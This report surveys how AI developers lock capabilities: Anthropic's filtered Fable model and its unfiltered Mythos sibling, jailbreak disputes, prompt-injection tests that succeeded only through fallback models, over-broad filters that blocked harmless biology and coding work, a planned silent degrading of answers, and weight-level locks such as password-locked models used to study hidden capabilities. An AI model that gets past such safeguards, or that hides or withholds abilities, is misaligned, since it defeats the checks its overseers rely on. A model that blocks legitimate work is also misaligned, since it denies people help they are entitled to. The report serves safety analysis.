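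There was no accepted scale for grading jailbreaks, so Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's grade depends on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. These criteria favor Anthropic's side of the June dispute, but they would at least give both sides something specific to debate.

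### What sharing one model contributed

Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos customers, so the bypass offered them nothing new. It mattered because it weakened the barrier between the public and the abilities those customers had. If Fable had been a separate model that never learned advanced hacking, a gap in its filters would have exposed much less, and the government would have had less reason to restrict it.

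The treatment of Opus 4.8 supports this explanation. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet the order did not cover it. Officials may have worried more about what else Fable's weights could do than about what Fable had done. This is only an inference, since officials gave no reasons in their letter and may not have known what Opus 4.8 could do when they wrote it.

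The shared weights do not fully explain why Mythos was suspended too. A government that wanted to keep powerful hacking tools from foreign nationals could have restricted Mythos whatever model the public was using. American users lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality, and it would have had the same problem with two unrelated models. The staged return shows that regulators can treat two settings of one model differently.

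Training a separate Fable might not have been possible anyway, given the doubts about whether data filtering can isolate hacking skill. Fable also has to stay good at programming, one of its main uses.

### Repairing a lock on a hosted model

Anthropic fixed the weakness within weeks by training a classifier to recognise the reported technique. It says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about methods that nobody has reported yet.

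The repair did not require a new version of the main model, and users had nothing to install. From July 1, every request made on Anthropic's own services passed through the new filter, while access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as soon as possible. If the model had been open-weight, anyone who had downloaded the flawed version could have kept using it.

The same central control made the outage total. Customers who relied on Fable lost it for nearly three weeks over a dispute they had no part in. A laboratory running the model on its own disconnected machines, as Google allows with Gemini, could have kept working. It could also have kept running the old safeguards, even if someone had found a way around them.

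### Harmless work that the filters block

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". If the classifiers blocked only clearly dangerous requests, even a small mistake would let one through. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak is more likely to unlock something harmless that was blocked as a precaution. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model, so its classifiers blocked more legitimate work.

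The July repair made this worse by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some users concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The practical effect on those users was much the same as if the model had been weakened, because a weaker model handled their hardest work.

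The biology filter was even broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Beneficial and dangerous biology can also be hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

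In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help interpret laboratory results or explain a symptom. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

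A lock is easier to adjust than a separate model. Anthropic moved the boundary of Fable's lock within two months without retraining the model. If it had instead kept most biology out of the training data, it would have had to train the model further to restore the harmless parts.

### The performance gap in version 5.1

Version 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, made it easier to measure how much the filters lower performance. Anthropic tested both settings of the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. It reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

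The gap of 5.1 percentage points is about 8% of Mythos's score. The weights are identical, so the gap should come from the safeguards and from chance. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes it to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". None of the listed subject areas is cybersecurity, so much of the gap probably came from mistaken blocks.

That number is imprecise, because each score has a standard error of about 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is roughly twice the standard error of the difference. If the footnote means that Anthropic ran the tests with older filters, users of the newer ones may lose less. The performance loss also depends on the kind of work. On some other tests, Fable scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened, because no fallback model took over.

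### What happens when a weaker model takes over

Sending a suspicious request to an older model limits how much expert help a user can get, but the older model may be easier to manipulate. This matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Even if the user is innocent, the filter can send the request to a model that is more likely to follow the hidden instructions.

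paddo drew attention to Anthropic's tests of this problem with Fable 5.1's safeguards switched on. In one coding test, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a response by that model. None succeeded against the 2,826 responses that Fable gave itself. In a test in which the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback.

These numbers show that a developer has to test the whole arrangement, including the fallback. They don't measure how much weaker the fallback is, because the filter sent it the requests that looked most dangerous. In a separate assessment of the model's behaviour, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

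### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable's visible fallback at least lets users know that a weaker model has answered. Anthropic originally planned to hide another safeguard, meant to stop people from using Fable to build competing frontier models. It argued that such use could speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the system card saying that in these cases Anthropic would reduce Fable's effectiveness without telling the user, rather than switch to another model.

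The methods included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, and applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

Hiding a safeguard helps security because attackers can learn from a visible block which requests the filter catches. But a user who gets a poor answer then cannot tell whether the model failed or the developer interfered. A mistaken intervention could waste weeks of legitimate research without anyone knowing to complain. The small share of traffic affected is only partly reassuring, because an affected organisation would not know it was affected.

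Anthropic changed course on June 11, two days after the launch, and updated the system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. It could act this quickly because it was hosting the model. Hosting also makes hidden changes possible, and customers have few ways to detect them.

### From version 5.1 to version 5.2

Version 5.1 improved the model and narrowed its filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still could not develop exploits or search compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers.

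Anthropic was therefore allowing everyone to do most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do in June. This fits its claim that the finding involved low-risk defensive work. It also shows that a developer can change which uses it permits within months, so anyone assessing a hosted lock needs to check what it currently blocks.

The locked capabilities also kept growing. In a test on an older version of the Firefox browser with some defences removed, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and paddo reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. The testers obtained four exploits with the help of a second model. Tests of a lock should therefore account for attackers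 who have other AI tools.

Anthropic also relaxed its rule on keeping data, which some customers had disliked. It began developing a system in which businesses store the records in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. This gives them more privacy, but in the meantime Anthropic has fewer records to search for attacks spread over many requests.

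The vetting programmes developed more slowly. By September, the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. The Cyber Verification Program offered less restricted Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow. Access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to a set of US organisations.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, are again the same model. Mowshowitz confirmed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations in both fields can now apply for Mythos through the company's recently expanded verification programmes. This should help researchers whose work the public filters block, but it also adds accounts through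 which a restricted ability could leak.

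## Building the lock into the weights

Anthropic's classifiers protect Fable only while Anthropic or a partner runs the servers. Some researchers have tried to build the lock into the model instead. In one design, the user puts a password in the prompt. In another, the server adds small sets of weights that make the model refuse. In the newest design, an authorised user rearranges the weights according to a secret key.

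*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to build the lock into the weights even for a hosted model. A separate filter can only accept or reject a whole answer. If an answer mixes permitted and restricted knowledge, an ordinary user gets nothing, even though the permitted part might have been enough. A model with the lock built in could leave out only the restricted part for unauthorised users. In practice, the SudoLM model refuses any question from those users on a restricted subject.

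There is still fairly little research on such locks. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image-generating models, finds much less work on locking than on watermarking and other ways to show who owns a model. The locks it covers are mostly meant to make a stolen model useless. A developer that offers access tiers has a harder task, because the public version must still perform well on everything except the restricted subject.

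### A password in the prompt

An early version of the password lock came from research on testing models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a safety evaluator could uncover an ability that a model was hiding. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The evaluator could fine-tune the model but did not know the password. Modest fine-tuning was often enough to recover the hidden ability.

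SudoLM applies the same idea to access control. Its key is a string of ten random tokens placed in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The key doesn't change the weights. The model processes it like any other text, and its training makes it answer restricted questions only when the key is present. Backdoors work the same way, but they are usually hidden triggers that an attacker plants in someone else's model.

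To train the lock, Liu and colleagues pair each question with a detailed answer and a refusal. For a restricted question, the detailed answer is the preferred one if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if it is absent. For any other question, the detailed answer is always preferred. Training then widens the following margin:

margin = gain in log-probability of the preferred answer − gain in log-probability of the rejected answer

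Each gain is measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The penalty for a question is −log σ(*β* × margin), where *β* is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is large when the model favours the wrong answer and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

Liu and colleagues tried this on three of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They first locked medicine, using questions that patients had asked doctors on an online forum. With the key, the Llama 3 version's medical answers scored 92.5 when graded by GPT-4, against 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical fine-tuning. Without the key, the locked model refused almost every medical question. On a general knowledge test, it scored 63.9%, slightly below the original model's 65.2%.

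Locking a narrower set of facts worked less well. The researchers taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and then locked the facts about 20 of them. The published accuracy figures imply that, without the key, the three models answered about 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 questions about those 20. This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests, in which all three models refused every restricted question when given a wrong key.

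Only that other test measured the lock's robustness. Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, so they were testing against an outsider who sends prompts and guesses the key. A ten-token key has far too many possible values to guess, and the lock's resistance to guessing is little evidence that it would resist jailbreaks or fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that SudoLM has one fixed key and only two levels of access, and that anyone with a leaked key could open the lock. If vetted laboratories all used the same key for virology, the developer could not cut off one without changing the key for the rest. Changing the key would mean retraining the model, because the model learned to recognise that particular key.

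### Adapters that make the model refuse

Locket, a method published in October 2025, does away with the password. Its developers had a commercial use in mind, in which chatbot customers pay to unlock individual features such as mathematics or programming. The user presents only an ordinary account. The server checks which features the account includes and attaches a refusal adapter for each of the others:

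weights in use = base weights + merged refusal adapters for the features the user lacks

Locket's base model has every ability, and its adapters suppress some of them, so the model is fully unlocked without the adapters. The LoRA adapters in the GRAM experiments instead added a restricted ability.

Each adapter learns from ordinary conversations to leave other abilities unchanged, and from questions about the locked feature to refuse. During the refusal training, software pushes the model's internal activations towards giving an answer, and the adapter learns to refuse anyway. This is meant to prepare it for jailbreaks whose wording was not in its training examples.

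Several refusal adapters at once can make a model refuse nearly everything. Locket prevents this by limiting the size of the merged adapter in each layer:

size limit in a layer = *τ* × size of the largest single adapter in that layer

The developer chooses *τ* by testing. If *τ* is too high, the model refuses permitted requests, and if it is too low, the lock fails. In the main experiments, the best values ranged from 0.45 to 0.9, depending on the model and which features were locked. A developer offering many combinations would have to tune and test each one, which takes away some of the convenience of a single model.

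The researchers tested Locket on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four features: mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. The models refused 100% of requests for locked features, and their scores on unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points. The relative loss can be larger. When the researchers locked database queries and general knowledge on Llama 3, its mathematics score fell by a quarter, from 28% to 21%. General knowledge tests include mathematics questions, so locking one partly affects the other. A lock on virology could affect the rest of biology in the same way.

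When the researchers extended the test to eight features, some locks began to leak once six were in place. A model with six locks still scored 12% on history questions that it should have refused. With seven features locked, its score on philosophy, the only one still unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%. All eight locks held when the researchers applied them together, so the leakage did not simply grow with the number of locks.

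The researchers tested Locket's resistance to jailbreaks with four published methods, using 1,000 questions from each feature. At most 5% of the attempts succeeded. The same methods succeeded between 12% and 97% of the time against password locks that the researchers built for comparison. The test counted any response without a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" as a success, even if the answer was wrong, so the share of attempts that yielded a useful answer may have been lower.

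All of these tests send prompts to a hosted service. They measure how well Locket resists a customer trying to use a feature without paying for it. They do not cover someone who has the weights and can choose whether to attach the adapters. In that respect Locket resembles Anthropic's external filters, although it works inside the network. The researchers expect an arms race in which stronger jailbreaks may get past the current adapters.

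Locket is still fairly practical for a developer that already hosts its model. It works on a finished model, and each adapter is less than 2% of the model's size. Attaching one takes about a second, once per session, and does not slow the answers. Customers also have no key to pass on, although they can still share a login.

### Keys that unscramble the model

Some designs combine an adapter with a key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) gives each of three roles (general use, programming and mathematics) its own key. The key can be part of the prompt, or the service can supply the role after checking the user. Khan trains an adapter so that the model does the task when the right key is present and produces a block message otherwise.

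The key also controls a step just before the model chooses its next word. K-OTG scrambles the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each possible word. It reorders the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies several reflections. The correct key reverses all of these operations. The scrambling changes with every request, so a pattern learned from one request should not help with the next.

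In tests on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right key produced useful output for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a key for another role did so for 3% to 8%. The model generated text about 40% more slowly than before, which Khan attributes partly to unoptimised code. The main quality tests used only 20 examples each, so small differences in those scores mean little.

In normal operation, however, the server returns the block message before an unauthorised request reaches the scrambling step. The protection then comes mostly from the server's check, with the scrambling as a second barrier. Khan assumes that the attacker can send any prompt but cannot remove the scrambling code or obtain the server's secret, and notes that someone with access to the files could steal the adapter. The tests covered missing and wrong keys, a narrower set of attacks than Locket faced.

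*LLA* (2025) puts the key in the hardware instead. The developer alters the weights so that the model works properly only on a licensed chip that holds the right key. Users have no password to copy into a message, but the lock covers the entire model. It could keep a company without a licensed chip from running the coding assistant, but it would not lock virology while leaving coding available.

### A secret rearrangement of the weights

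Tiered Language Models (TLMs), published in June 2026, are meant for developers who want to release their weights openly but still restrict some abilities. The attacker has downloaded the complete file, so the lock cannot depend on a server. The model page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* describes a TLM as one set of weights with a public tier and a keyed tier. Anyone who loads the file without a key gets the public tier. Authorised users also have a small key file that lists which pairs of weight blocks to swap to reach the keyed tier.

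The researchers call each arrangement of the weights a configuration. If *θ* stands for the weights as released and *K* for the key, the two configurations are:

public configuration: *C*₀(*θ*) = *θ*

keyed configuration: *C*ₖ(*θ*) = *θ* with the swaps listed in *K*

The public model and the model produced by applying the key contain the same numbers in different positions. The key swaps attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier words in the text, and units of the MLP blocks. If it swaps a unit in layer 3 with one in layer 9, each unit keeps its weights but receives different inputs and passes its output to a different part of the network. With enough swaps, the model computes something else. Applying the key again undoes the swaps and restores the public model.

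The main experiments rearranged about 5% of the eligible weights. In the 650-million-parameter model, this took 5 swaps of attention heads and 2,742 swaps of MLP units. Rearranging a model of up to a billion parameters takes under 4 milliseconds.

### Training one file to work in two arrangements

A developer cannot add this lock to a finished model. When the researchers swapped 5% of the weights in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A TLM has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements, and it does so in two stages.

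The first stage is pretraining, in which the software runs public text through both configurations. The weights that the key moves, which the researchers call tier weights, learn only from the keyed configuration, while the other weights learn from both. The public configuration therefore learns to work around the tier weights, so these can specialise later.

Running both configurations at every step, as the main experiments did, roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In a separate test, the researchers ran the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps, which added about 5% to the computation and worked nearly as well. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

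The second stage adds the restricted ability. The software fine-tunes only the tier weights, in their keyed arrangement, on private data. Because the same weights are also part of the public model, changing them could damage it or give it some of the restricted ability. The training objective, or loss, therefore has two main parts:

loss = keyed model's error on private text + *β* × change in the public model's predictions on public text

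The change is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If *p* is the probability that the original public model gave to each possible next word, and *q* is the probability it gives now, then:

KL divergence = sum over all words of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

If the model originally gave two words a 50% chance each and still does, the divergence is zero. If it now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The researchers set *β* to 0.1. A larger value protects the public model better but leaves the keyed model less room to learn.

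The KL term penalizes the public model for changing its behavior on public text, but it does not directly train the model to be bad at the restricted subject. That part of the separation comes from how the weights are arranged, and experiments were needed to test whether it worked.

### What the keyed models learned

The researchers trained TLMs with 180 million and 650 million parameters on public web text, then added three kinds of private ability. The keyed models learned new languages such as Spanish, learned to follow instructions, and memorised facts about 400 invented people. The public configurations of the same files barely changed and gained none of these abilities.

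The biographies were the strictest test. The people in them were invented, so a correct answer could not have come from the public text. Each person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and the researchers wrote these facts in every possible order so that the model could not rely on their position. They then gave the model three of a person's facts and asked for the fourth. The keyed configuration of the smaller model answered every question correctly.

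A TLM can also have more than two tiers. The researchers gave one model three keys and taught it German, then Turkish, then Spanish. The public model's average prediction error changed by less than 0.005 throughout. By comparison, the 180-million and 650-million models differed by about 0.34 on the same measure.

These tiers are cumulative, so someone with the Spanish tier also gets German and Turkish. This would suit a developer that ranks its customers by clearance. It would work less well if one laboratory needs virology and another needs cybersecurity, because the laboratory on the higher tier would get both. With GRAM's modules, the developer can grant each capability separately.

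### A key small enough to paste into a message

The key is small because it lists only which blocks to swap and contains no weights. If a model has *N* places and the key makes *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is:

*N*! ÷ ((*N* − 2*k*)! × 2ᵏ × *k*!)

With four places and one swap, there are six possible keys. For the 650-million-parameter model, there are so many possible keys that identifying one takes a theoretical minimum of about 104,000 bits, or 13 KiB. The plain text files the researchers use are larger. A LoRA adapter of comparable performance takes 11 MiB, more than 800 times that minimum. The researchers estimate that for a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would take 266 KiB and the adapter 1.9 GiB.

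A developer can easily send such a key to each vetted laboratory, but anyone there can also forward it. An 11 MiB adapter is easy to copy too, so at this scale the difference in size matters less than what the public file contains. A base model released without its adapter lacks the restricted ability, whereas a TLM release includes the weights that hold it, so the arrangement must stay secret for as long as copies of the file exist.

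The TLM paper gives two reasons for accepting this. Servers run more efficiently when every customer uses the same weights, and outsiders can't study adapters that are withheld. The second reason matters for open science, but a developer worried about virology may well prefer to leave the weights out.

TLMs are so far a research demonstration. The released models have between 20 million and 650 million parameters, and McGill-NLP publishes the key to the 70-million-parameter model with its weights so that others can study both tiers.

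### How the researchers tested the rearrangement

The researchers tested three attacks, all assuming that the attacker has the public file. In the first, the attacker also has half of the private data. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned the public configuration on 200 of the biographies, without the key, and then asked about the other 200. The model learned the biographies it was shown but got none of the others right, even after 100 passes through the data. Two comparison models that had not seen any of the biographies before fine-tuning did the same, so having the other 200 stored in the weights gave this attacker no measurable advantage.

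This is the best evidence for TLMs, and a much harder test than guessing a password. But it concerns isolated facts about invented people, and the researchers say future tests should use more realistic restricted abilities.

The second attack applied random portions of the correct key to the model, with 100 trials for each portion size. The model recalled almost none of the private facts until it had more than 90% of the key, after which its accuracy rose steeply.

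The third looked for traces of the private training in the weights. A simple statistical test partly identified the tier weights, scoring about 0.54 on a scale where 1 means finding all of them with no false alarms. The test did not show how the key rearranges them, so it did not unlock anything. The researchers still count the trace as a limitation.

They also acknowledge the limits of their results. Their models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. They tested three attacks, which do not cover everything that someone with the weights might try. There is no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure, and the enormous number of possible keys does not substitute for one. A developer could reasonably use TLMs for a paid feature whose loss it could tolerate, but the evidence is far too limited to justify openly releasing a model with dangerous virology knowledge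 locked inside.

### Withholding weights, or making them hard to change

Another way to protect a distributed file is to leave out some of the weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose AdaLoc in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. This method replaces a small set of especially important weights with zeros, and authorised users receive the original values as the key. Unlike a TLM key, this key contains information missing from the file.

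Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has all the locked weights, knows the network's design and can fine-tune the model with a limited amount of suitable data. On a test of sorting images into 100 categories, a model without its key scored 1.02%, about the same as guessing. They report that models with earlier kinds of lock scored up to 87% without a key. Those locks could lose their effect when an owner updated the model, whereas AdaLoc confines every update to the withheld weights.

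However, AdaLoc locks the whole model. This protects the owner's investment, but a user without the key has no working coding assistant, so there is no useful public tier. To create one, a developer would have to withhold only the weights that hold the restricted ability, which is close to what Roland and colleagues do when they delete a GRAM module before release.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead leaves the released model fully usable but restructures parts of the network so that further training costs more. That could discourage people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, but it also raises the cost for customers with harmless reasons to adapt the model. The paper follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The principle is a sensible minimum for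 any lock that ships with the weights, since attackers can read the published research.

### Which attacks each design has faced

A strong result against one kind of attacker does not carry over to another. The table shows what the published tests covered.

| Design | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Full possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Jailbreaks often worked in tests by Locket's developers | Tested; often recovered the ability | Tested only through fine-tuning |
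| SudoLM | Random wrong keys only; the models refused | Not tested | Not tested |
| Locket | Four jailbreak methods; at most 5% success | Not tested | Not tested |
| K-OTG | Missing and wrong keys; output mostly useless | Not tested | Not tested; assumes the attacker cannot remove the scrambling |
| Tiered Language Models | Ordinary use without the key; no sign of the private abilities | Tested with half of the invented biographies; recovered none of the rest | Partly tested, with incomplete keys and a search for traces |
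| AdaLoc (locks the whole model) | Not a test of separate abilities | Allowed for in the threat model | Near-chance accuracy without the withheld weights |

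## What happened to disabled processor cores and throttled graphics cards

Most of the locks in that table have faced only attacks that researchers chose. Chip makers have sold locked products to the public, including customers who could save or earn money by unlocking them. Like an AI developer, a chip maker can choose between one design with parts switched off and several separate designs, though a processor is otherwise not much like a language model.

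### Why one chip becomes several products

Manufacturers build processors on small pieces of silicon called dies. A die often has several cores, each of which can run a program by itself, and some cores come out faulty. If one of a die's four cores doesn't work, the maker can switch it off and sell the die as a cheaper three-core processor instead of throwing it away.

When production improves, the factory no longer makes enough faulty dies to meet demand for the cheap processor, so the maker has to disable cores that work. *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555* (Shimpi, 2010) describes this happening at the chip company AMD. The dual-core Phenom II X2 was a quad-core die with two cores switched off, at first because many dies had defects. As production improved, AMD probably had fewer defective dies to use. It could have designed a dual-core die, but that would have cost money and taken engineers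 away from newer products. Other makers have also found uses for dormant parts, and Intel has charged customers to switch some on.

A developer that locks one model instead of training two saves money in much the same way. AMD also sold a processor with its own smaller die, the Athlon II X2. That die had only two cores, so buyers had no disabled cores to unlock.

### Dormant cores in the Phenom II

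AMD released the three-core Phenom II X3 in February 2009. Two weeks later, TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* (2009) reported that an enthusiast in Korea had switched on the disabled fourth core through the firmware, the built-in software that sets up a computer's hardware when it starts. The enthusiast used a feature that AMD had added to help people run their processors faster than the rated speed.

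Buyers had a financial reason to unlock disabled cores. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* listed an X3 at $135 and a comparable quad-core model at $190. In January 2010, Shimpi unlocked a $99 dual-core chip and got roughly the performance of a $160 quad-core one. In one video-encoding test, unlocking raised the chip's speed from 10.9 to 21.1 frames per second.

Success depended on the individual chip, as the published tests show:

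| Tester | Processors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASRock, a motherboard maker, as reported by Tom's Hardware | An unstated number of Phenom IIs | Roughly equal shares unlocked and ran stably, unlocked but were unstable, or did not unlock |
| Tom's Hardware | Three quad-core chips with some of their fast cache memory disabled | All three regained the cache |
| Tom's Hardware | Three X3s | One gained a fourth core |
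| Shimpi, January 2010 | One Phenom II X2 | Gained both missing cores |
| Shimpi, December 2010 | One Athlon II X3 | Gained a fourth core |
| Shimpi, December 2010 | One Phenom II X2 | Gained one core, but could not start Windows with both |

Of the three X3 chips Tom's Hardware tested, the one from ASRock unlocked, and the ones from AMD and a shop did not. ASRock had picked its chip because it was known to unlock. The results table, reproduced in 3DTested's *Phenom II*, shows that the AMD and ASRock chips had the same production week and design revision, so a buyer could not tell them apart. Even the working chip froze within minutes in a demanding stability test, and the testers had to adjust it before it would run for an hour.

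"You can't count on core unlocking working," Shimpi (2010) wrote in *AMD's Winter Update*. That uncertainty gave AMD some protection, because anyone who needed a dependable quad-core computer still had a good reason to pay for one.

### AMD and the motherboard makers

AMD seems to have responded differently in public and in private. It told Tom's Hardware that the attention was helping sales and that it had no plans to stop enthusiasts. But within days of the first report, it asked motherboard makers to correct their firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 from Week 51 Batch Successfully Unlocks Fourth Core* (2009). One board maker also told Tom's Hardware that AMD was pressing it to update its firmware immediately.

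The update contained new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Gigabyte, another board maker, explained that any manufacturer adopting AMD's latest microcode would disable the unlock. The new version also fixed other faults, including random restarts, so owners who wanted to keep their extra core had to go without those fixes. Hardwidge (2009) reported in *ASRock unlocks extra cache and cores on Phenom II* that ASRock was already advertising the unlock as a selling point by March 20, 2009. ASRock planned to offer both versions of its firmware if it could not avoid the update.

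In 2010, AMD removed official support for unlocking disabled cores from its next generation of chipsets, the supporting chips on a motherboard. Board makers told bit-tech that customers had been unlocking processors and then blaming AMD when their computers were unstable (*AMD removed core unlocking fearing for reputation*, 2010). AMD had given its partners codes for activating the cores but declined to issue new ones.

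The board makers built replacements. According to SemiAccurate (2010), Asus had one ready when it announced its first board with the new chipset in March 2010. Asus had replaced AMD's circuit with its own and added a test that switched off bad cores. Gigabyte added a separate chip to its boards, and MSI released new firmware. bit-tech's *How AMD Core Unlocking Works* reports that the companies feared interest in AMD-compatible boards would fall, because Intel had a strong new processor at a similar price. Shimpi was still unlocking cores on an Asus board in December 2010, almost two years after the first report.

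AMD relied on these companies to enforce a restriction that cost them sales. A developer that distributes a locked model through partners could have the same problem if a looser lock would bring those partners more customers.

### AVX-512 on Intel's Alder Lake chips

A maker can disable part of a chip with a firmware setting or a physical change. The firmware setting is easier to change, both for the maker and for outsiders. To disable a part physically, the maker typically "fuses it off" at the factory, which permanently disconnects it inside the chip.

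Intel's Alder Lake processors, launched in November 2021, combine fast performance cores with smaller efficiency cores. Only the performance cores have circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that handle 512 bits of data at a time and speed up some software. An operating system cannot reliably predict which kind of core a program will run on, and a program that tried to use AVX-512 on an efficiency core could crash the computer. Intel therefore decided not to support AVX-512 on any Alder Lake core.

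Before the launch, Intel told journalists that it would fuse off AVX-512. Cutress and Frumusanu (2021), in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*, found a working option for it in the firmware menu of an Asus board. They concluded that Intel had only hidden the setting in the base firmware it gave to board makers, and that some of them had found it again. Gigabyte and ASRock boards also offered the option, and MSI soon promised it.

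Their unnamed contacts said that Intel had planned to include AVX-512 but dropped it late in development. Intel then no longer had to test it on every chip, so nobody had checked that it worked properly on the chips people bought. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs* reports Intel's position that it had never officially supported the feature and that enabling it could cause errors.

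Intel first tried to disable AVX-512 on Alder Lake chips with a microcode update, which it sent to board makers in January 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good* reports that MSI released firmware that got around the update. By March 3, Intel had announced that it would fuse off AVX-512 in the chips it made from then on. Intel's support page *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, last reviewed on March 25, 2022, acknowledges that the company had not done this on "certain early Alder Lake desktop products".

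PC Gamer expected the physical change to end the workarounds. The change didn't affect chips already sold, whose owners could keep AVX-512 by staying on older firmware. Published model weights are at least as hard to recall as those chips.

Intel had described a reversible change as permanent. The reviewers discovered this only because they had the product and tried it. A developer's claim that it has deleted a virology module should be checked the same way, although fine-tuning the released copy takes more work than opening a menu.

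### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's lock restricted one use of a product without affecting the others, so it was closer to a filter on a hosted model. Its GeForce graphics cards are made for video games, but their processors are also good at the repetitive calculations that people then used to earn, or "mine", the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners bought so many cards that gamers had trouble finding any.

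On February 18, 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would mine Ethereum at about half speed. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explains that the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would recognise signs of Ethereum mining and slow it down. Alongside this lock, Nvidia announced a separate line of mining cards, which had no display outputs and used chips that did not meet the GeForce specification.

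An Nvidia spokesman described "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, according to The Verge Today's *Nvidia rtx 3060 ethereum cryptocurrency mining*. Before the launch, PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* said that the driver "cannot be hacked".

The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, and within three weeks Nvidia had released a driver that let it mine at full speed without any hacking. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that the company had accidentally left internal development code in a version for software developers and Windows testers. The card was designed to reject drivers without Nvidia's digital signature, but it accepted this one because Nvidia had signed it.

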